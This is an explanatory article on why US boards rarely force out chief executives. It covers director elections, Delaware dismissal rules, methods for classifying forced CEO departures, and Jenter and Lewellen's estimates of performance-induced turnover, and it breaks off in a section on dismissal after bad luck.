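# CEO bargaining power over boards and the rarity of forced CEO turnover

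## How boards hire, oversee and remove chief executives

A chief executive officer (CEO) is the most senior manager of a company. In a publicly traded company, the CEO answers to a board of directors, a small elected body with the legal power to appoint and dismiss the CEO and set the CEO's pay. Boards seldom dismiss CEOs. In US data, researchers class only about 3% of CEOs a year as forced out. Proposed explanations include the bargaining power that a successful CEO gains over the board, the CEO's influence on who becomes a director, and the cost of finding a replacement. Each builds on how American companies divide authority between owners, directors and managers.

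### Shareholders, directors and the CEO

Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, who select the managers, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters* from the SEC, the US market regulator. A shareholder who dislikes the result can vote for change or sell. Most large US companies are registered in Delaware and so are governed by the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, under which the board manages the business or directs those who do. In practice, directors leave the daily running of the company to the CEO and meet from time to time to review it.

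A board at a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, typically has 10 to 12 members (Marchis-Mouren and Jones, 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*). Committees handle audit, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. About one director in four used to be a CEO and one in seven still is. The executive-search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) classes 86% of S&P 500 directors as independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no disqualifying financial or family tie to the company. Directors work part-time and earn an average of $336,352 a year, more than half of it in stock (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025, *2025 U.S. Board Index*). The CEO normally has a seat too, and chairs the board at 39% of these companies, down from 73% in 2004.

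### How directors get their seats

The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly meeting to elect directors, and nearby sections give each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes.

Usually, the sitting board names as many candidates as there are seats, and nobody runs against them. Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, which gives the seats to the nominees with the most votes in favour, so ten nominees for ten seats all win. In *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board*, Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026), three analysts at Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, point out that one vote each would in theory be enough, and describe the option to "withhold" a vote as purely symbolic.

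Most large companies have moved to majority voting, where a nominee needs more votes for than against. But a sitting director of a Delaware company who loses stays on the board until they resign, shareholders remove them or a successor qualifies. Companies therefore often require a losing director to offer a resignation, which the board may refuse.

Directors rarely lose elections. Average support for directors in the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly the whole US market, reached 95% in 2026, according to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026). This is weak evidence that shareholders are content, since they gain little by opposing a candidate who has no opponent. Among 22,635 director elections in the 2025 season, Rourke and colleagues counted 72 in which the nominee lacked majority support, about one in 300. Seven of those directors resigned, six offered resignations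 that their boards rejected, and the rest stayed on. The next season brought 63 such cases, and only four of those directors had left their boards, according to *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026).

An investor who wants different directors can nominate rivals. Until August 2022, shareholders had to choose between the company's slate and the challenger's; now one ballot lists every nominee. Investors who press companies for change, known as activists, lobbied for the new ballot but then won a smaller share of seats under it, according to Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024). Most of their influence comes through negotiation. Of 98 campaigns that ended in 2026, six went to a vote, and activists gained 57 of their 58 seats by settlement, according to Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review*, a memorandum from the firm Anteris Advisors.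 Saffari also counts 49 CEOs who left within a year of their company becoming a target. The campaigns may not have caused those exits, because poor results both attract activists and lead boards to reconsider the CEO unprompted.

Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors without cause, though they generally need to show cause at companies with staggered director terms. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on the CEO, so to replace one against the board's wishes, they must first replace directors.

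### What a dismissal involves

The formal rules make it easy for a board to vote out a CEO. The Delaware Code does not require misconduct or failure for removal. A majority of directors normally makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of eleven, six directors can meet and four can carry the motion. Directors may act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so a board that includes the CEO must meet to hold the vote unless the CEO also signs.

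A CEO's employment contract commonly promises severance, a payment if the company dismisses the CEO without cause. Dismissing one executive may also entitle others to leave with severance. Chief Executive's *Coping With Executive Departures* gives the example of a manager who may resign with severance if the company dismisses a particular colleague or changes the reporting lines.

When a chief executive leaves, the company needs a replacement immediately. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, the board appoints either a permanent successor or an interim one from management or its own members.

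Finally, the company must tell the market on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting major events between regular reports. The lawyer Cydney Posner's *Reminder* summarises the relevant item as covering the retirement, resignation, termination or removal of any director or top-paid executive. A separation agreement may need its own filing within four business days, and the company may have to publish the text, according to the law firm Foley's *Tricky Compliance Issues for Companies When an Executive Terminates Employment*. SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC let a company delay disclosing a new officer's appointment until it announces the appointment publicly.

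Firms often give a face-saving reason for a chief executive's departure, such as a wish to spend more time with family, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) observe in their survey of research on boards, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*. Anyone who counts dismissals has to decide which of these reasons to believe.

### The principal-agent problem

The usual reason given for having a board is the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to observe. Adam Smith described the problem in 1776, writing that directors of joint-stock companies manage "other people's money" and should not be expected to guard it with the "anxious vigilance" of owners.

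A hypothetical CEO owns 0.5% of a company's shares and is considering an acquisition that would destroy $100 million of shareholder value but make the company bigger, bringing pay and prestige that the CEO values at $2 million. The CEO would lose $500,000 as a shareholder but still come out $1.5 million ahead, and so makes the deal. An investor with 0.01% of the shares loses $10,000. If studying the deal well enough to object would cost $50,000, that investor sensibly does nothing, as does every other investor of the same size. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, call this a free-rider problem. A board helps because a few people check the CEO's decisions on behalf of all shareholders. But directors usually own small stakes too, so some of the same problem arises among them.

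Now suppose the CEO had no selfish motive, sincerely believed in the acquisition, and lost the $100 million anyway. Stricter rules would not have helped. The board has to work out whether the CEO has poor judgement or had bad luck, and one result is weak evidence either way. Suppose half of all potential CEOs are able and succeed in 60% of big decisions, while the other half are mediocre and succeed in 40%. After one failure, the probability that this CEO is able drops from 50% to 40%. After three in a row, it is about 23%. If changing CEOs cost nothing, the board should switch after the first failure, because a newcomer has a 50% chance of being able. If a change is expensive, a ten-point improvement may not justify it, in which case the board waits.

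Adams and colleagues make the same distinction between checking what managers do and judging how able they are. They doubt that boards can detect wrongdoing directly; directors depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Most theoretical work on assessment concerns ability. Audits, spending limits and pay tied to the share price can change how a CEO behaves, but they cannot make the CEO more able, so the board's main remedy for a lack of ability is to replace the CEO.

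The board's power to replace its CEO is an option in the financial sense, a right that has value even when the board doesn't use it. It has that value only if the board learns enough to know when to use it. For dismissals, monitoring means the board's effort to learn how good the CEO is and to act on what it learns.

In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and coauthors, which Adams and colleagues discuss, a board that monitors its CEO may do well to let the CEO pursue a doubtful project because the outcome tells it about the CEO's ability. Keeping a CEO after a bad decision therefore doesn't prove that a board is timid.

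### The right to remove and the ability to remove

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Boards and managers are among their examples. In their model a principal and an agent both try to find out what a set of possible projects is worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and then picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent wants. If she fails, she approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The agent is informed with probability *e*. Before the cost of gathering information, the principal can expect

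*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*,

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of it that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite.

If the board is the principal and is informed one time in five, while the CEO is informed nine times in ten, the CEO's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the board could legally overrule every one. The board still gets about 70% of *B* when its interests closely match the CEO's (*α* = 0.7), but only about 42% when they match poorly (*α* = 0.3). Overload, urgency and the need for several superiors to agree each shift real authority towards the agent, and a board of busy part-time directors is prone to all three.

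The model is about projects, but a decision to dismiss a CEO has a similar structure, with the further difficulty that directors get much of their information about the CEO from the CEO. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Courts also defer to the business judgement of directors who act loyally and carefully, a principle set out in the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Both rules make part-time oversight workable, but they also mean that a board that keeps a mediocre CEO in good faith faces little legal risk.

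Even when directors are well informed, enough of them must be willing to act. Hermalin and Weisbach note that a reputation for expert oversight can help a director's career, but so can a reputation for not making trouble for CEOs. Speaking first is also risky. In a model by Warther, which Adams and colleagues summarise, each director has a private impression of the CEO, and one who voices a bad impression and turns out to be in the minority may lose the seat. Most of a board could therefore share the same doubts without any member finding out. Some directors may not even see the task as theirs. In a survey by Demb and Neubauer, only 26% named succession and the hiring and firing of top managers as part of their job. That survey dates from around 1992 and only about 4% of its respondents were American, so it is a poor guide to US boards today.

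A board also needs a credible successor. In Spencer Stuart's survey of nominating committee chairs, 84% reported a formal emergency plan or a named interim successor, yet 69% spent ten hours or less a year on succession. An emergency plan covers a CEO who falls ill, but it may not produce anyone the directors prefer to the incumbent.

The last requirement is that the board can bear the cost of replacing the CEO. The company bears the severance, months of drift and loss of other executives. Directors face burdens such as extra work, a broken relationship and a public admission that they chose badly. Replacement cost includes all of these, but only the losses to the company give shareholders a reason to keep the CEO.

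A low rate of dismissal has several possible explanations. Most CEOs may deserve to stay. Replacing a CEO may do a company more harm than keeping a mediocre one. Boards may also have lost the power or the will to dismiss CEOs whom shareholders would be better off replacing. Even if a board is shown to be weak, its shareholders may not be worse off. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a strong board can threaten dismissal to extract pay concessions after the CEO has put in effort. A CEO who expects this makes less effort, so shareholders can end up better off with a board that finds it hard to fire the CEO. Because all these explanations predict few dismissals, choosing between them requires evidence on which CEOs leave, after what results, and how their companies perform afterward.

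## How forced departures are identified and how rare they are

A company that reports a chief executive's departure on Form 8-K usually has to give only the fact and the date, not the reason, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a report from exechange, a firm that studies CEO exits. The company has to describe the circumstances only if the CEO also sat on the board and either left it over a disagreement with the company or was removed from it for cause. About 31% of departure announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason. Researchers use the term "forced turnover" for departures they judge to have been dismissals.

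### Why dismissals look voluntary

Jenter and Lewellen point out in *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (2020) that the board and the CEO usually both want a departure to look voluntary. A CEO who appears to have retired keeps a better reputation and may keep more money. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research on companies that described a forced exit as voluntary to preserve the CEO's retirement and severance package.

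The board wants an orderly handover and may need the CEO's help with it. It also wants the CEO to honour any non-compete agreement, which a forced departure might invalidate. Firing a CEO "for cause" is even harder, and boards rarely try it. Contracts typically limit cause to fraud, embezzlement and similar misconduct, and a company that claims cause risks a lawsuit.

CEO exits are often negotiated and announced in ambiguous wording that outsiders have to interpret. In August 2024, Starbucks announced that its CEO, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" immediately after 17 months in the job. A regulatory filing the next day called his departure a termination by the company without cause.

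### Parrino's algorithm

Parrino (1997), in *CEO turnover and outside succession*, introduced the method that most later researchers have used. Jenter and Lewellen apply it in three steps:

1. If the press reports that the board fired or ousted the CEO, or that the CEO left under pressure or over policy differences, the departure counts as forced.
2. If the press reports nothing of the kind, age comes first. A departure at 60 or older counts as voluntary. A departure before 60 counts provisionally as forced, unless the stated reason is death, poor health or another position, or the CEO is retiring and announced it at least six months ahead.
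3. Researchers then re-examine the provisional cases from step 2. They change the label to voluntary if the press convincingly explains that the CEO left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the company, or if the CEO stays on as chair of the board or takes up that post.

The steps can be illustrated with two hypothetical CEOs whose boards have privately told them to leave. The first is 54. Her company announces that she is leaving today to pursue other interests, and newspapers report nothing further. Step 1 does not apply. Step 2 classifies her departure as forced because she is under 60 and her stated reason is not one of the exceptions. Step 3 does not change this classification, which is correct because her board did force her out.

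The second CEO is 62. His directors let him choose between retiring and being fired, and he retires. The company gives three weeks' notice and thanks him for his service, and the newspapers repeat the announcement. Step 1 finds no report of pressure, and step 2 wrongly classes the departure as voluntary because of his age. If he had been 59, the algorithm would have classed it as forced, even though the board would have done the same thing.

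Parrino's method probably misses forced departures more often than it mislabels voluntary ones as forced. Hermalin and Weisbach, in a 2017 survey quoted in exechange's *State of research*, judge that the departures it labels forced are likely to be correct, but that it misses dismissals when the press never learns of the pressure. The age rule matters because so many CEOs leave in their sixties. The average departing CEO in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, was 61.8 years old in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Jenter and Lewellen find almost no forced departures among CEOs aged 60 or over, yet these CEOs leave much more often when their company's shares have done badly, which suggests that some were forced out without being counted.

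The method can also count voluntary departures as forced. A 57-year-old who happily retires with five months' notice is classified as forced out unless the press explains the decision. Fee and coauthors, whom exechange also quotes, warn that journalists may be more likely to describe a departure as forced when the company has performed poorly, which would make dismissals look more closely tied to performance than they are. They also suspect that most CEO departures are involuntary, except among people near retirement age.

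### Databases, scores and board minutes

Gentry and colleagues classified 4,141 CEO departures between 2000 and 2018 by reading everything available about each one rather than applying a fixed rule. Trained students did most of this work, using news coverage and regulatory filings. The departures were sorted into eight categories: death, illness, dismissal for job performance, dismissal for personal conduct, retirement, a new opportunity, other (such as mergers and interim CEOs) and missing information. The database gives a short account of each case with links to the evidence, so users can change labels they disagree with. An independent coder who repeated 200 cases got matching results 87% of the time.

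Gentry and colleagues also compared their labels with three datasets from published studies. Correlations between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the datasets disagreed on between 10% and 25% of cases. Some disagreements came from clear errors. For example, one dataset recorded a dismissal at the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices when an interim CEO had gone back to his old job and later resigned from it.

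Other disagreements came from rules much like Parrino's. Ray Irani stepped down as CEO of Occidental Petroleum in 2011, in his mid-seventies, after large shareholders had called for change. He stayed on as executive chairman, and one dataset recorded an ordinary succession. Gentry and colleagues consider his exit a negotiated ouster that his large shareholding and two decades in charge made possible. Donald Peterson left as CEO of the telecoms company Avaya at 57, as it reported a steep fall in profit. He remained chairman for about two months, so another dataset classed his exit as voluntary. Powerful CEOs may be able to negotiate the terms that researchers treat as signs of a voluntary departure, so these rules may miss dismissals most often where CEOs have the most bargaining power.

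Even when coders read more evidence, a bias towards "voluntary" remains. Gentry and colleagues told their coders to assume that a departure was voluntary unless they found sufficient evidence against it, so a well-hidden dismissal is still coded as voluntary. The team's later release, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021, updated October 2024), covers a longer period. *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* is a second open dataset, also drawn from news reports, and covers 3,100 firms.

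The "push-out score" from exechange drops the division into forced and voluntary and rates each departure from 0 to 10. It counts how many of nine warning signs are present:

- a low age
- short notice
- a short tenure
- a weak share price
- no clear reason for leaving
- difficult circumstances at the company
- problems with the succession
- oddities in the form of the announcement
- oddities in its wording

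An openly forced exit automatically scores 10 on exechange's scale. Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks showed all nine signs and scored 9. For its headline figures, exechange counts exits that score 8 or more as forced.

A graded score suits a process in which a board can apply more or less pressure, but this one has serious limits. Part of the method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce it. The share price is one of the inputs, so using the raw score to test whether boards punish poor returns would be partly circular. David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts addressed this in *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) by removing the share price from the scores of 1,399 departures. CEOs with higher scores still tended to have worse returns, so the other signs do carry information about pressure from the board. But the scores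 were spread fairly evenly across the scale, with no natural gap between forced and voluntary exits, so the proportion counted as forced depends heavily on where exechange draws the line.

The most direct evidence of hidden dismissals comes from private minutes of board meetings. In a 2013 study that Jenter and Lewellen cite, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used such minutes and found cases in which boards had forced out CEOs without any public sign of it. This proves that hidden dismissals happen, but it cannot show how common they are across the US market, because very few companies let researchers read their minutes.

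### How often boards force CEOs out

Jenter and Lewellen list 14 earlier studies, which classified between 13% and 21% of departures as forced. Parrino's figure was 13%. Larger and more recent samples give higher shares. One such sample comes from *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025), which needed a count of firings to estimate how protection from dismissal affects CEO pay.

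| Source | Companies and years | Forced | All departures | CEO-years | Forced, share of departures | Forced, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenter and Lewellen | S&P 1500 firms, 1993–2010 | 619 | 2,560 | 20,435 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Lyman | North American listed firms, 1994–2019 | 1,260 | 5,005 | 42,513 | 25% | 3.0% |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018 | 1,023 | 4,141 | about 28,500 | 25% | about 3.6% |
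| exechange | Russell 3000 firms, 2017–2025 | about 890 | 2,705 | about 27,000 | 33% | about 3.3% |

A CEO-year is one CEO in office for one year. For the last two rows, the number of CEO-years is the size of the index multiplied by the number of years, so the yearly rates are approximate. The first two rows both use Parrino's method on overlapping sets of companies, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The agreement of the other two is more informative because they are based on different ways of identifying dismissals.

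The results also depend on which departures are included. Of the 1,023 dismissals that Gentry and colleagues found, 870 were for job performance and 153 for personal conduct. Leaving out the departures they coded as "other" or "missing" raises the forced share from 25% to 30%, though the number of dismissals stays the same. Jenter and Lewellen's figures cover only CEOs with three years of performance data. Without that restriction, their sample has 879 forced departures in 27,708 CEO-years, or 3.2% a year.

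Two common statements, that a third of departing CEOs are forced out and that 3% to 4% of all CEOs are forced out each year, are compatible because they use different denominators. Among 3,000 companies, about 300 CEOs (10%) leave in a typical year. If boards forced out 100 of them, that would be a third of departing CEOs but only 3.3% of all CEOs.

Dismissal is a fairly common way for a CEO's tenure to end, even though it is rare in any one year. A CEO who faces a 3% risk of dismissal every year for eight years, roughly the average tenure in Lyman's data, has about a 22% chance of being fired in that time. Lyman finds that about 26% of completed tenures ended in a firing.

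The 3% figure is best treated as a low estimate, because dismissals easily escape notice. In Jenter and Lewellen's classified sample, about 12.5% of CEOs left each year for any reason, so the dismissal rate cannot have been higher than that. If half of the departures classified as voluntary were actually forced, the yearly rate would be nearly 8%. To avoid guessing, Jenter and Lewellen also estimate performance-induced turnover, meaning departures that would not have happened if the company had performed well, regardless of who made the decision.

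### Departures from 2024 to 2026

The rate of forced departures varies widely around its long-run average. By exechange's count, boards in the Russell 3000 forced out 48 CEOs in 2017 and a record 134 in 2024, or roughly 1.6% and 4.5% of the CEOs in the index. The forced share of departures rose from 18.7% to 41.6% over the same period, then fell to 39.8% in 2025. If 2025 had an average number of departures, that share implies about 120 forced exits, or 4% of CEOs. The exact figures depend on exechange's cut-off for a forced departure, but the cut-off alone probably doesn't explain the near-tripling between 2017 and 2024.

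Overall turnover was also high in 2025. S&P 1500 companies named 168 new CEOs, equal to about 11% of the index and the most since 2010, according to Spencer Stuart. The rise was strongest among small companies, which appointed 70 of the new CEOs, while appointments at mid-sized companies fell from 47 to 39. Across 13 stock indices worldwide, departures rose from 202 in 2024 (Russell Reynolds Associates, *Record number of CEOs left their roles in 2024*, 2025) to 234 in 2025 (Russell Reynolds Associates, *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*). But in the S&P 500 the change was only from 58 to 59.

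Counts for a single industry can even differ on whether turnover rose or fell. Spencer Stuart found that new CEO appointments in technology, media and telecoms nearly doubled in 2025, from 18 to 33, while Russell Reynolds Associates found that departures of technology CEOs halved, from 40 to 20. Spencer Stuart counts arrivals at US companies of all sizes and includes media, while Russell Reynolds counts exits from large companies worldwide.

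O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* recorded 101 CEO departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total in nine years of tracking. Most of the fall came from Japan's Nikkei 225, where departures dropped from 30 to 19. In the S&P 500 they dropped from 36 to 30. An earlier edition, by O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, put first-quarter S&P 500 departures at 22, up from 21 the year before, so the entire S&P 500 decline came in the second quarter. O'Kelley and Combe suggest that rising share prices may have eased the pressure on CEOs. That is plausible, but the S&P 500 decline of six departures is small enough to be chance.

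## How much poor performance raises the risk of losing the job

Turnover-performance sensitivity is how much a CEO's yearly chance of departure rises as the company's performance falls. Older studies found that it was low. In the studies Jenter and Lewellen review, CEOs of companies in the bottom tenth for performance were only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be forced out in a given year than CEOs of companies in the top tenth.

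A gap that small gives a CEO little reason to fear being dismissed for poor performance. For example, dismissal might cost a CEO $10 million in lost pay and prospects. If falling from the top tenth of performers to the bottom tenth adds four percentage points to the yearly risk of dismissal, the expected cost of that fall is $400,000 a year.

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a CEO's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. A decision that destroyed $100 million of shareholders' wealth would therefore cost the CEO about $325,000. Incentives from share ownership were large compared with those from dismissal, and Jensen and Murphy concluded that the threat of dismissal did little to motivate CEOs. In *CEO Incentives* (1990), they recommended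 strengthening that threat, and a later abstract of the article describes this goal as largely accomplished.

Other researchers took the small gap as a sign of entrenchment, or protection that keeps a CEO in the job when replacing them would benefit shareholders. But all these studies measured forced departures, so their results depended on the rules used to distinguish dismissals from retirements.

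### Departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen instead measure performance-induced turnover, which does not require sorting departures into forced and voluntary. It includes a CEO who retires early after three bad years and one whom the board fires for such results, but not one who loses the job over a personal scandal at a thriving company.

They include supposedly voluntary departures because these also become more common as results worsen. Each year, 6.8% of CEOs whose companies ranked above the 95th percentile for performance left in departures that Parrino's algorithm classes as voluntary, compared with 13.7% of those whose companies ranked below the 5th percentile. If these had all been ordinary retirements, the two rates should have been similar.

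Jenter and Lewellen assume that two independent processes end a CEO's tenure. One has nothing to do with performance and removes the same share of comparable CEOs at every level of results. The other grows stronger as results worsen. The total chance of departure at performance level x is then

P(x) = P_other + P_perf(x) − P_other × P_perf(x).

The last term avoids counting anyone twice, such as a 65-year-old who was about to retire anyway and whom the board would otherwise have fired. Rearranging gives the performance-induced rate:

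P_perf(x) = (P(x) − P_other) / (1 − P_other).

Nobody can observe P_other directly. The simpler of Jenter and Lewellen's two estimators assumes that poor performance causes no departures at all in the top tenth of companies, so that the departure rate there, P_top, can stand in for P_other:

P_perf(x) = (P(x) − P_top) / (1 − P_top).

The analysis covers 23,399 CEO-years and 2,727 departures at large, medium and small US companies between 1993 and 2011. Performance is the company's share return relative to its industry over the year of departure and the two years before, scaled by the shares' volatility. A statistical model estimates a separate departure rate for each tenth of companies, ranked by performance, after allowing for company size, dividends, and the CEO's age and tenure.

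The yearly departure rate was 18.73% for CEOs in the bottom tenth by performance and 7.69% for those in the top tenth. If the top tenth's rate is what would occur whatever the results, 769 of every 10,000 CEOs in the bottom tenth would have left anyway. Another 1,104 left because of performance, about 12% of the 9,231 who would otherwise have stayed. (Jenter and Lewellen calculate this rate for each CEO and then average, which gives 12.2%.) Across all companies, the performance-induced rate averaged 4.4% a year, and these departures made up 38% of the total.

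This estimate is probably too low, because a company in the top tenth may still have lost a CEO who would have stayed if results had been even better. The second estimator, the two-probit model, fits both processes to the data at once and lets the performance-induced rate fall smoothly towards zero without reaching it. It uses how steeply departures still decline among strong performers to estimate how many of those departures depend on results. The model estimates that 2.1% of CEOs a year leave because of performance even at the 95th percentile of performance. The average across all companies is 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

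| Type of departure | Strong performance | Weak performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All departures | 7.5% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Forced, by Parrino's algorithm | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Voluntary, by Parrino's algorithm | 7.6% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Performance-induced, simpler estimator | 0% | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Performance-induced, two-probit model | 2.1% | 13.3% | 6.4% |

These are yearly rates from Jenter and Lewellen's models. Strong and weak performance mean the 95th and 5th percentiles, except for the simpler estimator, where they mean the top and bottom tenths. The forced and voluntary rows come from a slightly smaller sample.

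In the earlier example, a 12-point increase in risk would raise the expected cost of falling to the bottom tenth from $400,000 to $1.2 million if a quiet exit cost the CEO as much as a public firing, though it probably costs less. Even in the bottom tenth, more than 80% of CEOs kept their jobs for another year. A CEO whose company stayed there for three years would have about a 46% chance of leaving in that time, compared with 21% for a CEO whose company spent three years in the top tenth.

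### How far to trust the estimates

Jenter and Lewellen tested their estimators on 500 simulated samples with known true rates. The two-probit model recovered those rates almost exactly, and the simpler estimator gave slightly low estimates. This shows that the calculations are sound, but not that real departures follow the assumed pattern, because the simulated data had the two processes built in.

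Both estimates, 38% and 55%, depend heavily on a fairly small number of departures at very successful companies. The simpler estimator puts the rate of departures unrelated to performance at 7.7% a year, and the two-probit model puts it at 5.6%. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates. If other companies often hired away successful CEOs, the top tenth of companies would also lose CEOs because of good results, and the method would underestimate how many leave because of bad results. Jenter and Lewellen cite evidence that such moves are rare.

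Two further problems probably push the estimates down. First, boards have information about a CEO that outsiders lack, so share returns only roughly measure the performance that boards judge. Second, if investors expect the board to replace a failing CEO, the share price already includes some of the benefit they expect from a successor, which makes the company look healthier than it is.

The more serious limitation for measuring the board's power is that the method counts CEOs who chose to leave. Jenter and Lewellen argue that a company benefits when a bad match ends, whoever ends it. That is reasonable for studying how well companies are run. But the method doesn't distinguish a CEO who resigns because the directors are about to act, which is evidence that the board can remove people, from one who retires because he or she is tired after two bad years. It could also misclassify a CEO in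 failing health who retires after the company does badly, since the model allows for age but not for illness.

So the 38% to 55% range is not the share of CEOs whom boards dismiss. It does show that more than a few of the departures labelled voluntary are linked to results. In Jenter and Lewellen's classification, 41% of those departures were more likely than not caused by poor performance, compared with 82% of those labelled forced.

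### Long-serving CEOs and founders

Forced departures become much rarer the longer a CEO stays in office. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, the yearly rate falls from 4.6% in the second year to 3.3% in years seven and eight, and to 1.0% from year 17 on. Earlier researchers attributed this decline to growing entrenchment, perhaps because CEOs gain influence over who sits on the board.

Performance-induced departures fall from 7.0% in the second year to 6.2% in years seven and eight and 5.3% from year 17 on. This is a drop of about a quarter, whereas forced departures fall by more than three-quarters.

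Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the difference to the age rule in Parrino's algorithm. Someone who became CEO at 48 reaches the cut-off age of 60 after 12 years, so the measured dismissal rate would fall with tenure even if boards treated every CEO the same.

The pattern is similar for founders. They have a slightly lower rate of forced departure than other CEOs (2.5% a year against 3.1%) and a slightly higher rate of performance-induced departure (7.9% against 6.9%), although the second difference is small enough to be chance. Founders are much less likely than other CEOs to leave for reasons unrelated to performance (3.4% a year against 6.3%). Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited, because boards are willing to replace even founders and long-serving CEOs who underperform.

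The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the age rule distorts the figures. Older CEOs can usually afford to retire, so more of the departures that the method counts late in a tenure may be the CEO's choice rather than the board's. Selection works in the opposite direction. CEOs who reach their 17th year have survived many chances to be removed and are probably better than average, so some decline would be normal even if the board were completely free to act. Jenter and Lewellen accept that their results do not by themselves reject models in which a CEO's power grows with tenure. Lyman, who fits a model of CEO pay and dismissal to more recent data, still finds that entrenchment makes replacement costly.

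### How much of a CEO's record boards use

In the standard model of CEO dismissal, a CEO has a fixed ability that the board cannot see. Each year's performance equals that ability plus random noise. The board updates its estimate of the CEO's ability after every result and fires the CEO if this estimate, known as perceived ability, drops below a threshold.

Suppose one year of results is as informative as everything the board knew when it hired the CEO. After *t* years, each year's result has a weight of 1 / (*t* + 1) in the board's estimate. That weight is a half after one year and a tenth after nine. The model therefore makes two testable predictions: old results should matter as much as new ones, and a single bad year should matter less as the CEO's tenure lengthens.

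Jenter and Lewellen reject the first prediction and find little support for the second. Performance three years before the departure year affects the chance of departure about a third as much as performance one year before, and performance four years before has almost no effect. The pattern is similar for departures classed as forced, except that performance four years before still has a small effect. Boards also do not become noticeably less responsive to new results during a CEO's first ten years. The current year's performance affects the chance of departure more in years seven and eight than in year two.

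One explanation is that a CEO's ability changes. Ability here includes how well the CEO suits the company, which can shift when a new technology arrives or when a company that needed to expand now needs to cut costs. If a year's changes double the board's uncertainty about the CEO, the previous year's results should get half the weight of the current year's. To match the data, these changes would have to be so large and frequent that a CEO's performance four years ago reveals almost nothing about the CEO's current ability.

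That is hard to believe of every company, and other explanations could produce the same pattern. Boards may use the threat of dismissal to keep CEOs working hard, which would make it sensible to judge them on recent effort. Directors also learn from private conversations and meetings, which can make old public results look less important than they were. But private information should help boards reach a settled view sooner, so it cannot explain why they still react strongly to new results after a decade. Directors may also give too much weight to recent results, and the departure data cannot show whether they are doing this or have good reason to discount older ones.

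In each case, a strong record protects a CEO for only a few years. A CEO with six excellent years followed by three poor ones is more likely to be fired than the fixed-ability model implies.

### Scandals and pressure from investors

Good recent results appear to protect CEOs even after misconduct at their companies. Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 CEOs who were in office at the end of a period of misconduct that later came to light, such as false accounting or backdating stock options. Over the next five years, 21% of them left each year, compared with 12% of CEOs in other years.

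When Jenter and Lewellen added misconduct to the two-probit model, they found that misconduct raised the rate of performance-induced turnover from 6.2% to 16.5% a year but had no significant effect on departures unrelated to performance. They infer that boards will forgive misconduct if performance is good enough. The result is only suggestive, because few companies combine a scandal with outstanding returns, and a small sample can hide a real effect. The data also cover all CEOs in office at the time of the misconduct, including those who did nothing wrong.

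Performance-induced turnover was also more common when investors put pressure on the company. The rate was 11.9% instead of 6.3% in the year an activist investor disclosed a stake of more than 5% or the year after, and 10.1% after large institutions sold heavily. Departures unrelated to performance did not rise significantly in either case. The investors may have caused some of these exits, or they may have been reacting to the same bad news as the board.

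### Dismissal after bad luck

A board evaluating its CEO should ignore events the CEO could not control. If an oil company's shares fall 40% while its competitors' fall 35%, most of the loss comes from the industry, and the board should judge the CEO only on the remaining five percentage points.

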